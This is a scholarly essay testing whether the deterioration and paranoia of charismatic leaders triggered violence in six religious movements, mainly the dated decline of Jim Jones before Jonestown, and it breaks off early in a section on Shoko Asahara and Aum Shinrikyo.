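# Leader Deterioration and Paranoia as Triggers of Group Violence

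## The claim, its terms and how to test it

Between 1978 and 2000, members of six religious movements killed themselves, their fellow members or strangers. More than 1,800 people died, according to published counts. Each movement had one or more leaders who claimed gifts that ordinary people lack. Several of these leaders were visibly deteriorating by the end. Jim Jones slurred his words over the loudspeakers of his settlement in Guyana, Joseph Di Mambro had cancer and diabetes, and Marshall Applewhite wrongly believed he was dying of cancer. Many journalists have inferred that the leader's deterioration caused the group's violence.

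John Walliss, in *Charisma, Volatility and Violence*, compares the six:

- More than 900 members of Peoples Temple, a Californian movement, died at Jonestown, Guyana, on 18 November 1978, after Jones ordered them to drink cyanide while armed guards stood by.
- The Branch Davidians, a Seventh-day Adventist splinter group under David Koresh, lost seventy-four people by Walliss's count (seventy-six by that of Catherine Wessinger, in *The Charisma of David Koresh*) in the fire that ended a 51-day standoff with US authorities near Waco, Texas, in 1993.
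- About seventy-four members of the Order of the Solar Temple, which Di Mambro led with Luc Jouret, died in ritual murder-suicides in Switzerland, Quebec and France between October 1994 and March 1997.
- Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese group under Shoko Asahara, released the nerve gas sarin on the Tokyo underground in March 1995, and Walliss links it to at least twenty-three earlier murders.
- Thirty-nine members of Heaven's Gate, Applewhite among them, killed themselves in March 1997, expecting a spaceship behind the Hale–Bopp comet to collect them.
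- Around 780 members of the Movement for the Restoration of the Ten Commandments of God died in Uganda in the spring of 2000, in murder-suicides whose details are still unclear.

### A strong claim and a weak one

In its strong form, the claim is that a leader's decline causes the group to turn violent, and that the group would have stayed peaceful if the leader had remained well, sober and out of trouble. In its weak form, the decline is only a precipitant, an event or condition that sets off violence in a group already prone to it. In this form, beliefs, isolation and obedience make the group prone to violence, and the leader's decline determines when it begins.

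The weak form of the claim appears in government guidance on warning signs of violence. The Canadian Security Intelligence Service's *Doomsday Religious Movements* (2002, first issued in December 1999) distinguishes what predisposes a group to violence from what triggers it. The predisposing factors are apocalyptic beliefs, charismatic leadership and the actions of the authorities. A separate list gives early-warning signs that a group is moving from belief to action, and two of them concern the leader's condition. These are the arrest of leaders on minor charges, which humiliates the group, and uncertainty about the leader's physical health, which threatens his control. The agency counted the failing health of one Solar Temple leader among the signs that came just before the deaths of 1994.

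The list shows which signs violent groups gave, but not how often groups that give those signs go on to kill, because the agency drew it from published accounts and its main examples had already turned violent. The same document cites an estimate of 1,200 active cults worldwide, roughly 400 of them with doomsday philosophies. Presumably many of those 400 had leaders who fell ill or ended up in court, so leaders who declined without mass violence matter as much to the argument as Jones or Asahara.

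The strong and weak forms also predict different histories. If the strong form is true of a group, its record should show no killing, no rehearsal of death and no doctrine permitting either until the leader had begun to decline. Under the weak form, preparations may be years old, provided that the decline comes before the final act and something connects the two. The weak form is easier to believe for bad reasons, because something is nearly always going wrong around a group in its last year, and a writer who knows the ending can pick any of it as the trigger.

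### Authority that needs constant proof

Both forms assume that the leader's condition matters far more in these groups than a chairman's health matters to a company. The reason is the kind of authority involved. In *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization*, the German sociologist Max Weber (1922) distinguished three kinds. Rational authority rests on rules and offices, and traditional authority rests on custom. Charismatic authority rests on followers accepting a leader's claim to exceptional gifts, with no office or law behind it.

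Sociologists mostly use "charisma" for a relation between a leader and followers, rather than for a personal quality as in everyday speech. Bryan Wilson, whom Walliss quotes, wrote in 1975 that charisma belongs to the relationship between believers and the man they believe in, and called it "a successful claim to power". *Charisma disenchanted* (2013), a close reading of Weber and his critics, likewise attributes charismatic authority more to the followers' recognition than to the leader's magnetism.

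Followers can stop recognizing a leader's authority. A bishop who falls ill is still a bishop, but a prophet whose authority rests only on the claim that God speaks through him has to keep proving it. In Weber's account, a prophet must work miracles and a warlord must win battles, or followers may conclude that the gods have deserted their leader. Weber also cites the emperor of China, whom droughts, floods and military defeats could force into public penance or even abdication, because misfortune was taken as a sign that he lacked the required virtue. Doyle Paul Johnson (1979), in *Dilemmas of Charismatic Leadership*, applied the idea to Jonestown and added that even a man with delusions of grandeur needs other people to keep confirming them, which bears directly on paranoid leaders.

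Lorne Dawson's *Crises of Charismatic Legitimacy and Violent Behavior in New Religious Movements* (2002) traces the danger to leaders' mishandling of problems that charismatic authority always brings, not to charisma itself, which armies, firms and churches look for in leaders. Dawson (2009), in *The Study of New Religious Movements and the Process of Radicalization in Terrorist Groups*, names four of these problems: keeping up the leader's image, keeping followers from identifying with the leader too strongly, turning personal rule into settled offices and procedures (which Weber called routinization), and achieving new successes. In Dawson's account, the leaders of the violent groups mishandled all four in similar ways. As their groups stagnated or became unstable, desperation grew, and radicalization followed fairly quickly.

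Illness, drugs and fear of prosecution are not among Dawson's four problems, but they fit his argument, since a leader who is sick, drugged or frightened will probably manage all four worse. On this reading, a leader's decline does harm by weakening his ability to maintain his authority. This role is smaller than the one the press gives it, and more plausible.

### Charismatic crisis

A charismatic crisis is a period in which followers or the leader begin to doubt the leader's claim. Walliss finds three kinds of crisis in the groups he compares.

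A rebuff is a snub or loss of reputation, real or perceived. For example, Asahara ran for the Japanese parliament in February 1990 and predicted that he would get the most votes. He got 1,783 of the roughly 500,000 votes cast in his district, and afterwards announced that Aum would stop trying to save the world and save only its own members.

Another is exposed trickery. At Solar Temple rituals, members saw swords hanging in the air and visits from "ascended masters", supernatural teachers Di Mambro claimed to be in contact with. In 1990 the member who ran the lighting confirmed the suspicions of Di Mambro's son Elie that these effects were staged, using props, slides and a battery taped to a sword hilt. Elie told others, and many members left and asked for their money back. Walliss also puts failed prophecy under this heading, in the fairly rare cases where a leader cannot explain the failure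 away.

The remaining kind is loss of health. Walliss writes that all but one of the leaders were in real or perceived ill health before the end, though he gives medical details for only four: Jones, Asahara, Applewhite and Di Mambro. He thinks most groups get through such crises, and that the crises were enough on their own to bring on the deaths only in Heaven's Gate and the Ugandan movement. In Peoples Temple, the Solar Temple and Aum, he argues, they combined with other pressures, typically real or imagined opposition from outside. He thinks outside opposition played the larger part in the case of the Branch Davidians.

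Crisis and decline overlap but are different. Asahara's election defeat was a crisis that involved no decline in his health. A leader with a drug habit is in decline, but there is no crisis as long as his aides manage to hide it. Heaven's Gate fits Walliss's definition badly, since its members do not seem to have doubted Applewhite at all. They feared that he would die and leave them with no guide to the next world. A leader's illness can therefore affect a group by weakening faith in him, or by making followers who still believe in him feel that they must act before he dies.

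### Four forms of decline

Illness is the plainest form of decline. It includes believed illness, a disease the leader was sure he had, whether or not doctors ever found it. Believed illness counts as a decline in its own right because the conviction could have affected him and the people around him even if an autopsy later showed that he had no cancer, for example.

Drug dependence often accompanies illness, and the two are hard to separate when a leader medicates himself for pain that may not have a physical cause.

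Legal jeopardy is the leader's own exposure to arrest, prosecution, a custody order or a ruinous lawsuit. Unlike the other forms of decline, it comes from outside and can be a result of violence as easily as a cause. A leader whose followers have already killed someone, for example, has good reason to fear the police. Researchers therefore need to check with particular care whether the legal danger came before the violence.

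Paranoia here means a persistent and unwarranted conviction that others intend harm. The word describes behaviour, and is a diagnosis only where a clinician made one. Judging whether the conviction is unwarranted is difficult because some of these groups did have enemies, including aggrieved relatives, lawyers, reporters and, at Waco, armed federal agents. A leader can correctly believe that the authorities are watching him but badly misjudge what they intend to do.

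### The timing test

Five questions put the claim to the test for any one leader:

1. What was the decline, and which of the four forms did it take?
2. How good is the evidence for it?
3. When did it begin?
4. When did the group first kill, or first plan, rehearse or teach its own death?
5. By what route did the leader's state reach the followers' actions?

The date in the fourth question is easy to set too late, because a group has usually turned toward violence before the famous final day. Dawson observes that the case studies keep finding an earlier point at which the leader changes doctrine to permit death as a way to transcendence, or deadly force in the group's defence. In Peoples Temple he identifies it with the "white nights", when Jones tested loyalty by having members rehearse mass suicide. In Heaven's Gate it was the reversal of an earlier teaching against suicide. Dawson thinks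 that what the authorities do matters much less after that point. If the leader's decline began after the change of doctrine, it cannot have caused that change, though it may still have determined when the deaths occurred.

Establishing the order of events is not enough, because a leader may fall ill and his group may later kill for unrelated reasons. The fifth question addresses this. Dawson (2002) objects that the popular explanation, a leader's greed, lust or mental instability, does not explain why so many people put their lives in his hands. For the leader's condition to cause the violence, it must affect his followers by some route. He may give an order, rewrite doctrine around his own fears, or become too ill to govern and leave decisions to his inner circle, the few aides who control access to him and carry out his orders. The *Encyclopedia of Religion and Society* describes another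 route, in which believers find sacred reasons for a revered leader's whims (the psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton called this the "deification of idiosyncrasy") and no institution exists to restrain him. How much each route matters compared with outside pressure is a separate dispute.

### Diagnosis from a distance, and hindsight

Evidence about a leader's mental state is usually the weakest evidence in a case, because few of the people who have offered diagnoses ever examined the leader. Remote diagnosis means inferring a disorder from sermons, recordings and other people's memories. *The Role of Psychotic Disorders in Religious History Considered* even applies modern neuropsychiatric principles to the revelations of prominent religious figures whom no living doctor could have met. Such work can raise possibilities but cannot rule them out.

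Charismatic leaders are also hard to diagnose because claims of a special mission, private messages from God and powerful enemies look like clinical symptoms but are typical of apocalyptic leaders. A diagnosis based on them may only restate, in medical language, that the man led an apocalyptic movement, and thousands of such leaders never hurt anyone. Someone making a diagnosis after a massacre also knows the outcome, so judgements made beforehand deserve more weight. During the Waco siege, according to Wessinger, FBI behavioural scientists told their superiors about Koresh's psychopathologies and how he was likely to react to an assault. They were still assessing him from outside, but they made a prediction that events could prove wrong.

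Survivors' testimony is indispensable because they knew the leaders and saw things that no outsider saw. But it is retrospective. People who have lost friends and years of their lives look back for the moment when things went wrong, and they come to remember small oddities as more significant than they seemed at the time. For example, there are two kinds of evidence about Jouret's state of mind after his conviction in Canada on a charge arising from an attempt to buy a gun with a silencer. One former member later recalled a tired and disillusioned man whose mind had changed. Police wiretaps recorded Jouret complaining of tiredness and eager to leave the world. The two accounts agree, but the wiretaps carry more weight because nobody on the line knew what was coming. Letters, medical examinations and other recordings from the time have the same advantage.

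Dawson points to a subtler bias in the record. The leader is often the only member of the group the public knows anything about, so his ailments are recorded while other members' doubts and panic are not. Explanations that avoid psychology lack evidence too. Johnson, who traced Jonestown to ordinary strategies for holding on to power, conceded that he was interpreting events after the fact and that nobody could know whether the motives Johnson proposed were behind Jones's crucial decisions.

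The evidence of leader decline in the Ugandan movement is thin. It consists of a rumour, which appeared in several reports after the deaths, that Joseph Kibwetere, one of the leaders, was dying of AIDS. Nobody has dated the onset of the supposed illness or shown that it influenced anyone. The rumour is not about the movement's prophet, Credonia Mwerinde, who claimed to receive messages from the Virgin Mary. Walliss does document a charismatic crisis, though from patchy sources. The leaders predicted the end of the world for 1992, then for 1995, then for 31 December 1999. When that date also passed, Mwerinde announced a new one, 17 March 2000, but many members wanted their donations back. She had her priests list the discontented members. According to witnesses, members who submitted complaints were called to a meeting with the leaders and never seen again. The mass deaths followed in March.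 On present evidence, the group killed on a very large scale after its prophecies failed, with no demonstrated decline in any leader, so decline cannot be a necessary condition for killing of this kind.

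## Jim Jones: drugs, fever and a custody case

Jim Jones, a white preacher from Indiana, founded the racially integrated church that became Peoples Temple in Indianapolis in the 1950s. He moved it to rural northern California in 1965. In the early 1970s it expanded into San Francisco and Los Angeles, where it ran homes for the elderly and foster children and attracted a mostly black membership. By then he was openly preaching communism, which he called "apostolic socialism". In the summer of 1977 he and hundreds of followers left for Jonestown, a farm settlement that members had been building in the Guyanese jungle since 1974.

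Jones showed all four forms of decline. He depended on drugs, said he had several serious diseases, faced a custody order and lawsuits, and believed that the US government was conspiring against him. If a leader's decline ever caused a mass death, this looks like the case. But he first proposed collective suicide in 1973, while his career was still rising, and preparations for death then ran alongside his deterioration for five years:

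| Date | Jones's condition | Steps towards collective death |
|---|---|---|
| 1970–1973 | Takes stimulants, painkillers and tranquillizers, mostly in secret | Proposes mass suicide to his inner circle after eight members leave (1973) |
| 1976 | Holds public office in San Francisco | Inner circle rehearses suicide |
| September 1977 | Fears arrest in a custody case | Declares a siege and threatens mass suicide by radio |
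| December 1977–March 1978 | Overweight, often incoherent, claims several diseases | Whole settlement drinks supposed poison as a test |
| April–October 1978 | Fever, cough and slurred speech by August | Five or six drills, by one resident's count; two trusted aides defect |
| November 1978 | Cannot walk unaided | A congressman visits, sixteen members leave with him, and the rest die |

### Drugs from about 1970

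The earliest dated evidence of Jones's drug abuse is a fight with his wife. According to Maaga (1998), in *From Jones the Person to Jonestown the Community*, Jones was reportedly taking stimulants, painkillers and tranquillizers to suit his mood by about 1970. Marceline Jones, a nurse, took the drugs from his medicine chest and flushed them down the toilet while he struggled with her. In the Indiana years she had injected him with vitamin B12 after his frequent collapses. He had access to Darvon, a prescription painkiller, but nobody knows whether he abused it then. A member who left in 1973 said he was probably already a heavy narcotics user.

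Brittni Criglow writes in *You Don't Tell God He's Got a Drug Problem* that David Wise, an associate pastor, found the stimulant dextroamphetamine in Jones's toiletry bag in the early 1970s. Jones used stimulants to get through long, energetic services and sedatives to sleep afterwards. Around the same time he began wearing dark glasses, which he said protected his followers from the holy energy in his eyes. Criglow thinks they hid the redness that drugs caused. Wise said they also hid that Jones was reading from notes.

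All of this is recollection, much of it recorded after the deaths, but the accounts agree that Jones was using drugs by the early 1970s. He continued to function for several years. *How the Millennium Comes Violently* (Wessinger, 2000) recounts that the Temple helped elect George Moscone mayor of San Francisco in 1975 and that Jones became chair of the city's Housing Authority the following year. His closest aides knew about the drugs but most members did not, so his drug use did little to weaken his authority.

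Jones seems to have been suspicious of other people before he began using drugs. During his Indianapolis years, he reportedly accused a woman who had playfully pushed him on a balcony of trying to kill him. Writers have since diagnosed a delusional disorder from biographies, but Carlton Goodlett, a San Francisco physician and newspaper publisher who supported the Temple, formed an impression while Jones was alive. Jones used to call him from Guyana between two and four in the morning, usually about some threat to the Temple. In *Notes on Peoples Temple* (1989), Goodlett recalls suspecting "manic depressive tendencies" and then dropping the idea, because he thought anyone who challenged the status quo had to be a little paranoid to survive.

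### Fever and slurred speech

Observers dated Jones's physical decline to the end of 1977, when his mother died. Debbie Layton Blakey, who helped manage the Temple's money, moved to Jonestown that December after several months away from him, and later described him as a wreck. He had gained a lot of weight. He complained of cancer, a heart condition, a lung fungus and a recurring fever of 105°F, and he was taking painkillers, tranquillizers and amphetamines, which made his speech more incoherent.

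Maaga suspects that the illnesses gave Jones an excuse for his drug use and his shrinking part in daily life. The illnesses may even have helped his reputation at first, because members regarded lack of sleep as proof of commitment and could see a sick leader as one who had given his health for them.

In August 1978 a doctor, Goodlett, did find that Jones had a fever. Marceline Jones had urged him to come because she feared that her husband had tuberculosis or cancer. Goodlett found Jones pale and tired, with a deep, dry cough and a temperature that swung between 96°F and 102.8°F. X-rays were normal, with no sign of pneumonia, tuberculosis or cancer. Goodlett tried to reassure Jones that he had no disease, but added that a fungus might have infected his lungs. In the previous nine months, Goodlett had seen nine cases of valley fever, a fungal infection, in California.

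The higher figure of 105°F comes from Jones's complaints and from his medical staff. Time's *Paranoia And Delusions* reported that Jones's doctor had mentioned both that temperature and the lung fungus to Charles Garry, the Temple's lawyer. If Blakey remembered correctly, Jones was claiming a lung fungus eight months before Goodlett suggested one, so Goodlett may have supported an idea Jones already had.

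It is unclear how much Goodlett knew about the drugs. Maaga cites him as saying that Jones was "frying his brain" and that the refrigerator in Jones's cabin was well stocked with drugs. In his own essay, Goodlett writes only that drugs may have weakened Jones if the reports of growing dependence were true, and he denies newspaper claims that he was Jones's personal physician. Goodlett had lent his medical licence to the Temple's clinic in San Francisco and printed the Temple's newspaper, so he had some reason to play down what he had seen.

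The evidence for the last three months is better because some of it was recorded at the time. On several recordings from the autumn of 1978, Jones slurs his words and loses track of what he is saying while reading the news to the settlement. Andrea Walker, who had enjoyed her first months at Jonestown, told an interviewer that things changed in August, when Jones began holding meetings every night and was so sick that he addressed them by loudspeaker from his house. His son Stephan saw him stagger in front of members and urinate off a boardwalk a few yards from a meeting. On 7 November, two US embassy officials had lunch at Jonestown and reported that Jones slurred his speech and was mentally confused. He wore a gauze mask and could not walk without help. At about that time, another son, Jimmy, found him in bed and thought he was nearly comatose.

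### What the autopsy can and cannot show

Military pathologists examined Jones's body in the United States on 15 December 1978, four weeks after he died of a gunshot wound to the head. The body had decomposed in the heat and had already been embalmed.

The pathologists found toxic levels of pentobarbital, a barbiturate, in Jones's tissues. The amounts in the liver and kidneys were within the range that generally kills, but the amount in the brain, which matters most for breathing and heartbeat, was below it. They concluded that the drug had probably not killed him, citing the low level in the brain, the tolerance that people can develop to barbiturates, and the variation in lethal doses between people.

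Maaga treats the result as proof that Jones had taken pentobarbital long enough to build up resistance, but the pathologists wrote only that such tolerance can develop. A large dose shortly before death might also leave more of the drug in the liver than in the brain, and embalming makes the measurements uncertain. The autopsy therefore confirms that Jones took a lot of a sedative near the end of his life, while the evidence that he had done so for months comes from the recordings and the witnesses.

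The pathologists found no disease. Maaga concludes that Jones had none of the illnesses he claimed, and Goodlett's X-rays also suggest that he did not have cancer. Jones may still have believed that he had cancer and a heart condition. An infection is harder to rule out, because decay and embalming can destroy its traces and because Jones did have a fever in August, which nobody has explained.

### The withdrawal hypothesis

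Criglow has proposed amphetamine withdrawal as another cause of Jones's condition at the end. Surviving inventories from Jonestown list Valium, Thorazine, Quaaludes, painkillers and surgical tranquillizers, but no prescription amphetamines. The autopsy found no amphetamines either. In October 1978 Jones sent an aide round Georgetown, the Guyanese capital, to buy another hundred vials of injectable Valium, but apparently no stimulants. Criglow infers that Jones's amphetamine supply had ended after at least six or seven years of heavy use, and that his aides and nurses tried to ease him through withdrawal with more barbiturates and painkillers. This could have left him depressed, suicidal and prone to mysterious physical complaints. Criglow also draws on personal experience of amphetamines.

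This is possible, but the evidence for it is only that amphetamines were not found. The inventories record the community's stock, and Criglow has found no primary source naming the drugs in Jones's own cabin, where a man who hid his habit would have kept them. Traces of amphetamine are also hard to detect in an embalmed body. Withdrawal cannot explain how the fevers began, since Blakey heard Jones complain of them when, by her account, he was still taking amphetamines. Sedatives are enough to explain the slurring and staggering.

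The hypothesis would matter most if the idea of suicide had come from withdrawal, but Criglow places withdrawal's effects in late 1978, after the whole settlement had already rehearsed suicide.

### Talk of suicide, drills and white nights

In 1973 eight young members left the Temple and accused its leaders of racism and elitism. In response, Jones led his inner circle in its first discussion of mass suicide. Maaga (1998), in *Freedom and Loyalty, a Deadly Potion*, interprets the proposal as a protest against the group's break-up, or possibly a way to prevent it. Maaga also finds that Jones's later threats of suicide tended to follow defections. In 1976 the inner circle began to rehearse mass suicide. Wessinger describes the first drill as a loyalty test.

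The alarms at Jonestown were called "white nights". Most books, including Dawson's account of the moment when Temple doctrine changed, use the term for the suicide rehearsals. Maaga read the Temple's own papers and found that members used it for any threat to the community, to which suicide was one of several possible responses. The suicide rehearsals therefore need to be counted and dated separately from white nights in general.

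Blakey said that the entire settlement went through a suicide drill in March 1978 at the latest. Jones told the residents that mercenaries would torture them if they were taken alive. Everyone, children included, lined up and drank a small glass of red liquid that they understood to be poison. After the forty-five minutes it was supposed to take to kill them, he told them that it had been a test and that they would soon have to kill themselves. Jerry Parks, a resident who left on the last day, counted five or six drills in the seven and a half months he lived there.

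Members who were neither ill nor drugged also argued for death and wrote essays about it. Many accepted that they might have to kill the children to keep capitalists from "brainwashing" them. On 14 March 1978, member Pamela Moton wrote to the US Congress that the group would rather die than be harassed from one continent to the next. That summer Mike Prokes, the Temple's public relations man and a former television news bureau chief, wrote to the *San Francisco Examiner* that members had found something to die for.

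Jones's physical collapse therefore cannot explain the idea of mass suicide, the first drills or the threats of 1977, because they all came before it. The drill of March 1978 took place after he had begun to deteriorate but months before he was at his worst. Drugs are harder to rule out as a cause, since he was probably taking them before 1973. But the eight defections are an obvious reason for the 1973 proposal, and nothing connects it to his drug use.

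### The Stoen custody case

Grace Stoen, a member of the Temple, gave birth to a son, John Victor, in January 1972. Her husband Timothy, a lawyer and one of Jones's most trusted aides, signed an affidavit that Jones was the father. Grace left the Temple in July 1976 and Timothy in June 1977. The boy stayed with the Temple and went to Jonestown.

A California court awarded custody to Grace, and around the beginning of September 1977 her attorney arrived at Jonestown with a summons but could not find Jones or the boy. After the attorney left, Jones came back and claimed that the Guyanese army was besieging the settlement. Wessinger writes that someone fired shots into it for three days and nights, while *Peoples Temple Timeline* describes a six-day siege that Jones staged. Over the radio, Jones told Marceline, who was in the United States, that they would all commit suicide, and she frantically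 obtained assurances from Guyanese officials that nobody would attack.

Jones telephoned Goodlett because a Guyanese court had asked him to appear in Georgetown, and he feared that the authorities would seize him there and send him back to the United States. Goodlett advised him to attend the hearing and told him that he did not need to barricade the approaches to the settlement. According to Goodlett, Jones calmed down after a long talk. Jones could still be persuaded at this stage, although Goodlett adds that he seldom followed advice.

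The inner circle saw the boy as standing for every child in the settlement. Carolyn Moore Layton, a former schoolteacher who was Jones's partner and the mother of another of his sons, wrote that no child would feel safe again if they handed John over. She expected similar attempts to follow. Jones refused to give the boy up out of fear, and she reached the same decision through orderly political reasoning.

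The best evidence linking the case to mass death is a sworn statement that Blakey gave at the US embassy on 12 May 1978, the day she defected and six months before the deaths. She believed that Jones would force everyone to commit suicide if the Guyanese court returned John to his mother. She added that the poison was already at Jonestown and that there were plans to kill anyone who refused. Maaga trusts this statement more than the better-known affidavit that Blakey signed five weeks later, after anti-cult campaigners had influenced her. Blakey was right about the method, but the deaths did not follow a court order. No court took John away, and he was still at Jonestown on the last day.

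### Real enemies and drug-fed suspicion

Jones had enemies before he was visibly ill. In August 1973 a fire badly damaged the San Francisco church, and Temple members blamed local neo-Nazis. American Nazi Party members threatened them and their children, and someone slashed their tyres. That October the Temple's board decided to set up the mission in Guyana.

The pressure increased in 1977. On 1 August the magazine *New West* published former members' accounts of beatings and other abuse. The Concerned Relatives, a group of defectors and members' families that Timothy Stoen helped to lead, pressed reporters and officials to investigate. The US Postal Service returned Social Security cheques meant for residents of Jonestown, worth about $37,000 a month, and did not resume proper delivery until December 1977. In February 1978 the tax authorities announced that they were examining the Temple's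 income. In May Stoen sued Jones and the Temple for more than $56 million.

In one case, such pressure fed suspicion. Jeannie Mills, a defector, alleged that Jonestown was stockpiling illegal weapons, which Wessinger regards as false. The allegation prompted a US Customs investigation that began in February 1977. Customs passed its report to Interpol, and Guyanese police showed Temple leaders an Interpol document based on it. In December Carolyn Layton wrote to her parents that she had seen the accusations herself and that the conspiracy was "indeed real". She had good evidence that officials were circulating false charges, and from this she inferred a coordinated plot to destroy the Temple.

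Jones's drugs probably made that inference easier for him. Heavy amphetamine use can cause or worsen paranoia, and Criglow argues that it did so in Jones's case, while accepting that some of his fears were justified. Criglow cites the journalist Ethan Feinsod, who wrote that Jones kept overreacting to situations that his earlier overreactions had created. At Jonestown the leaders screened incoming mail, confiscated passports and sedated people who tried to leave, which made some residents more determined to escape. Those who got out described what they had seen, which brought more reporters and officials, and their attention convinced Jones that he had been right.

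Jones's drug use may not explain the whole process, because he manufactured some of the danger himself. He faked heart attacks and staged gunfire that he blamed on the CIA, among others. A man can sincerely fear an attack and also stage one to keep his followers obedient, so the siege of September 1977 is weak evidence of how far he had lost touch with reality.

The other reason is that people who were not dependent on drugs shared his fears. Garry, the lawyer, told the leaders that he could find no evidence of a government conspiracy and advised them to admit investigators. They turned instead to Mark Lane, an attorney known for his theories about the Kennedy assassination, who promised to sue the FBI and the CIA. On 5 November 1978 Annie Moore, Jones's nurse and Carolyn Layton's sister, sent Jones a memo suggesting that another aide was plotting to poison him. By then the whole inner circle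 was habitually suspicious, and would probably have remained so even if Jones had recovered.

### Ryan's visit and the last defections

Leo Ryan, a California congressman, arrived at Jonestown on 17 November 1978 with reporters and some of the Concerned Relatives. Jones had refused to admit him and relented only after Ryan came anyway. *Transcript of House Committee NBC Tape Notes* records that on the plane Ryan carefully told the relatives that they were not part of his official inquiry. The distinction meant little at Jonestown, where his party included the three enemies residents feared most: the press, the relatives and the US government.

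During the visit, a resident named Vernon Gosney slipped an NBC reporter a note asking for help leaving. Others came forward, and sixteen people left with Ryan. Most belonged to the Parks and Bogue families, who had followed Jones since Indiana. Jim Bogue managed the settlement's agriculture. Jones begged Jerry Parks to stay, offering to pay the family's fares if they waited a few days. When Parks refused, Jones said, "I have failed."

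Jones had lost fewer than one resident in fifty to defection. Ryan had told him that his report on the settlement would be mostly favourable and that he had seen nobody held by force. Goodlett believed that drugs may have left Jones feeling helpless, and that his physical health may have contributed as much as anything else to the decision to destroy the settlement. Drugs could well have kept Jones from seeing how small the loss was, but he had also overreacted in 1973, when he was in reasonable health and responded to eight defections with talk of suicide.

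On the afternoon of 18 November, gunmen from Jonestown attacked Ryan's party at the nearby airstrip, killing him and four others. Jones then called the settlement together. Christine Miller, a sixty-year-old member, argued that a few departures were not worth everyone's lives. Other members shouted her down, and Jim McElvane, the Temple's former head of security, told her that she was alive only because of Jones. Medical staff had prepared a mixture of cyanide and tranquillizers, which people drank or were injected with, starting with the children. In all, 918 people died that day, including 909 at Jonestown, of whom 294 were under eighteen. Walliss writes that armed guards stood by, while Wessinger finds no evidence that anyone was forced at gunpoint.

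### Who was governing Jonestown?

Maaga argues that isolation in the jungle made Jones less important, whereas most writers assume it made members more dependent on him. A farm settlement of about a thousand people needed specialists in livestock, carpentry and medicine, which Jones knew little about, and department heads worked with considerable freedom. A clinic with trained staff replaced the faith healing that had once drawn people to him, and there is no sign that he performed any healings in Guyana. As the drugs made him unreliable, his inner circle took over responsibility for the settlement. Most of the circle were young, educated white women, including Carolyn Layton and Maria Katsaris, who handled the money.

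The aides also managed his drugs. In California Marceline had tried to limit what he took. At Jonestown Annie Moore controlled the supply, so nobody else knew how much he was getting. Investigators found a letter in his cabin in which she described trying to put him to sleep and her frustration at the bad side effects. Karen Layton, another aide, travelled to Venezuela to buy medicines for the clinic. The aides were therefore partly responsible for the incapacity that left them in charge, though nothing suggests they planned it.

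On this account, the question is why the aides carried out the order, since Jones had talked of suicide for five years and had always called it off. Stephan Jones recalled that in the last months his father gave many orders that followers knew he would withdraw. When the summons arrived in September 1977, Jones told the guards to shoot to kill. Some hours later he told them to stop intruders instead, and Stephan said everyone had understood it was a show.

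Maaga speculates that the final order may have been one more loyalty test for Jones, and that this time the aides took it seriously. About half the residents were children or elderly, and the people who looked after them were worn out. The aides could see that Jonestown was not supporting itself and that Jones's behaviour was making matters worse. Two members of their own circle had already left, Blakey in May and Teri Buford in October. The aides saw leaving as betrayal, but if they stayed they would have to watch the community fall apart. A collective death might at least preserve it as a political symbol. In an undated letter, Annie Moore weighed suicide against armed resistance as a matter of tactics, and worried that in a fight the enemy might arrive before all the children were dead.

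Events on the last day offer some support. During the catastrophe, women in the leadership made the practical decision to send three men with suitcases full of the Temple's money for the Soviet embassy.

There is also evidence that Jones was still in command. In *The Last To Die*, Moore (1985) writes that Jones planned Ryan's death as carefully as his own, sending one man to destroy the congressman's plane in the air and a second group when he learned there would be two planes. Rebecca Moore is the sister of Carolyn Layton and Annie Moore, so her account shifts blame away from her own family. However, the recording of the final meeting also shows that Jones was not helpless. Wessinger calls his speech rambling, yet Jones answered Miller's objections one after another and persuaded people to stay and die. Maaga concedes that the aides relied on his remaining authority with ordinary members.

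*Lines & Strings*, a critique of the documentary *The Women Behind the Massacre*, objects that the film uses Maaga's book to blame four women, although Maaga never held them responsible. She argued that Jones could not have planned the deaths alone, which still leaves him much of the blame.

If Maaga is right, Jones's decline contributed indirectly, by taking him out of the daily running of Jonestown and persuading capable people that the project was lost. If Moore is right, he could still plan and give orders, and his fears and long-standing response to defection matter more than his physical collapse. Neither account gives much reason to think that a healthy Jones would have let sixteen people go in peace. The more defensible claim is that he had stopped every earlier rehearsal, but by November 1978 he either no longer wanted to stop or no longer had enough control over his aides to make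 them stop.

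## Shoko Asahara: illness, fear of attack and an expected raid

Aum Shinrikyo is a clearer test than Jonestown of whether the leader's decline came before the violence. Its members killed people over more than six years, and confessions and trials have established the dates of most of the murders. At Jonestown almost everyone died on one afternoon, so arguments about timing have to rely on rehearsals and threats.

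Asahara, whose real name was Chizuo Matsumoto, grew up in a poor family on the southern island of Kyushu. Glaucoma had left him blind in one eye and with about 30 per cent of normal vision in the other, and he went to a boarding school for the blind. He sold herbal remedies in Tokyo until 1982, when, according to Walliss, he was jailed for twenty days for selling fakes, including tangerine peel in alcohol. In 1984 he started a yoga group with fifteen followers, which became Aum Shinrikyo in 1987. His followers accepted him as an enlightened guru, and he claimed to be an incarnation of the Hindu god Shiva. By 1995 Aum had about 10,000 members in Japan, including some 1,200 renunciants, who had cut off their families, given Aum their property and moved into its communes.

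| Date | Asahara's condition and fears | Killings and weapons |
|---|---|---|
| 1988 | Ill in bed, blames the initiations he has given | A member dies during austerities and the leaders hide it |
| 1989 | Faces exposure by a defector and a lawyer | Followers murder both, and the lawyer's wife and baby |
| 1990 | Blames a conspiracy for his election defeat | Attempt to poison Tokyo with botulinum fails |
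| 1993 | Aum claims that enemies are gassing its communes | Anthrax attempt fails; chemists make sarin |
| 1994 | Looks ill, sounds hoarse, reportedly tries LSD | Sarin kills eight in Matsumoto; followers kill suspected spies |
| March 1995 | Learns that police are about to raid Aum | Sarin kills thirteen on the Tokyo underground |

### The first deaths

Asahara fell ill before anyone in Aum committed murder, though writers on his health usually discuss a later illness. In 1988 he took to his bed, convinced that he had made himself sick by giving more than 8,000 initiations. Many of these were *shaktipat*, in which a guru supposedly passes spiritual energy to a disciple by touch. Wessinger writes that Asahara despaired of saving humanity single-handedly. He read the Book of Revelation in bed and identified with its suffering Lamb, and in 1989 he published two books about Revelation.

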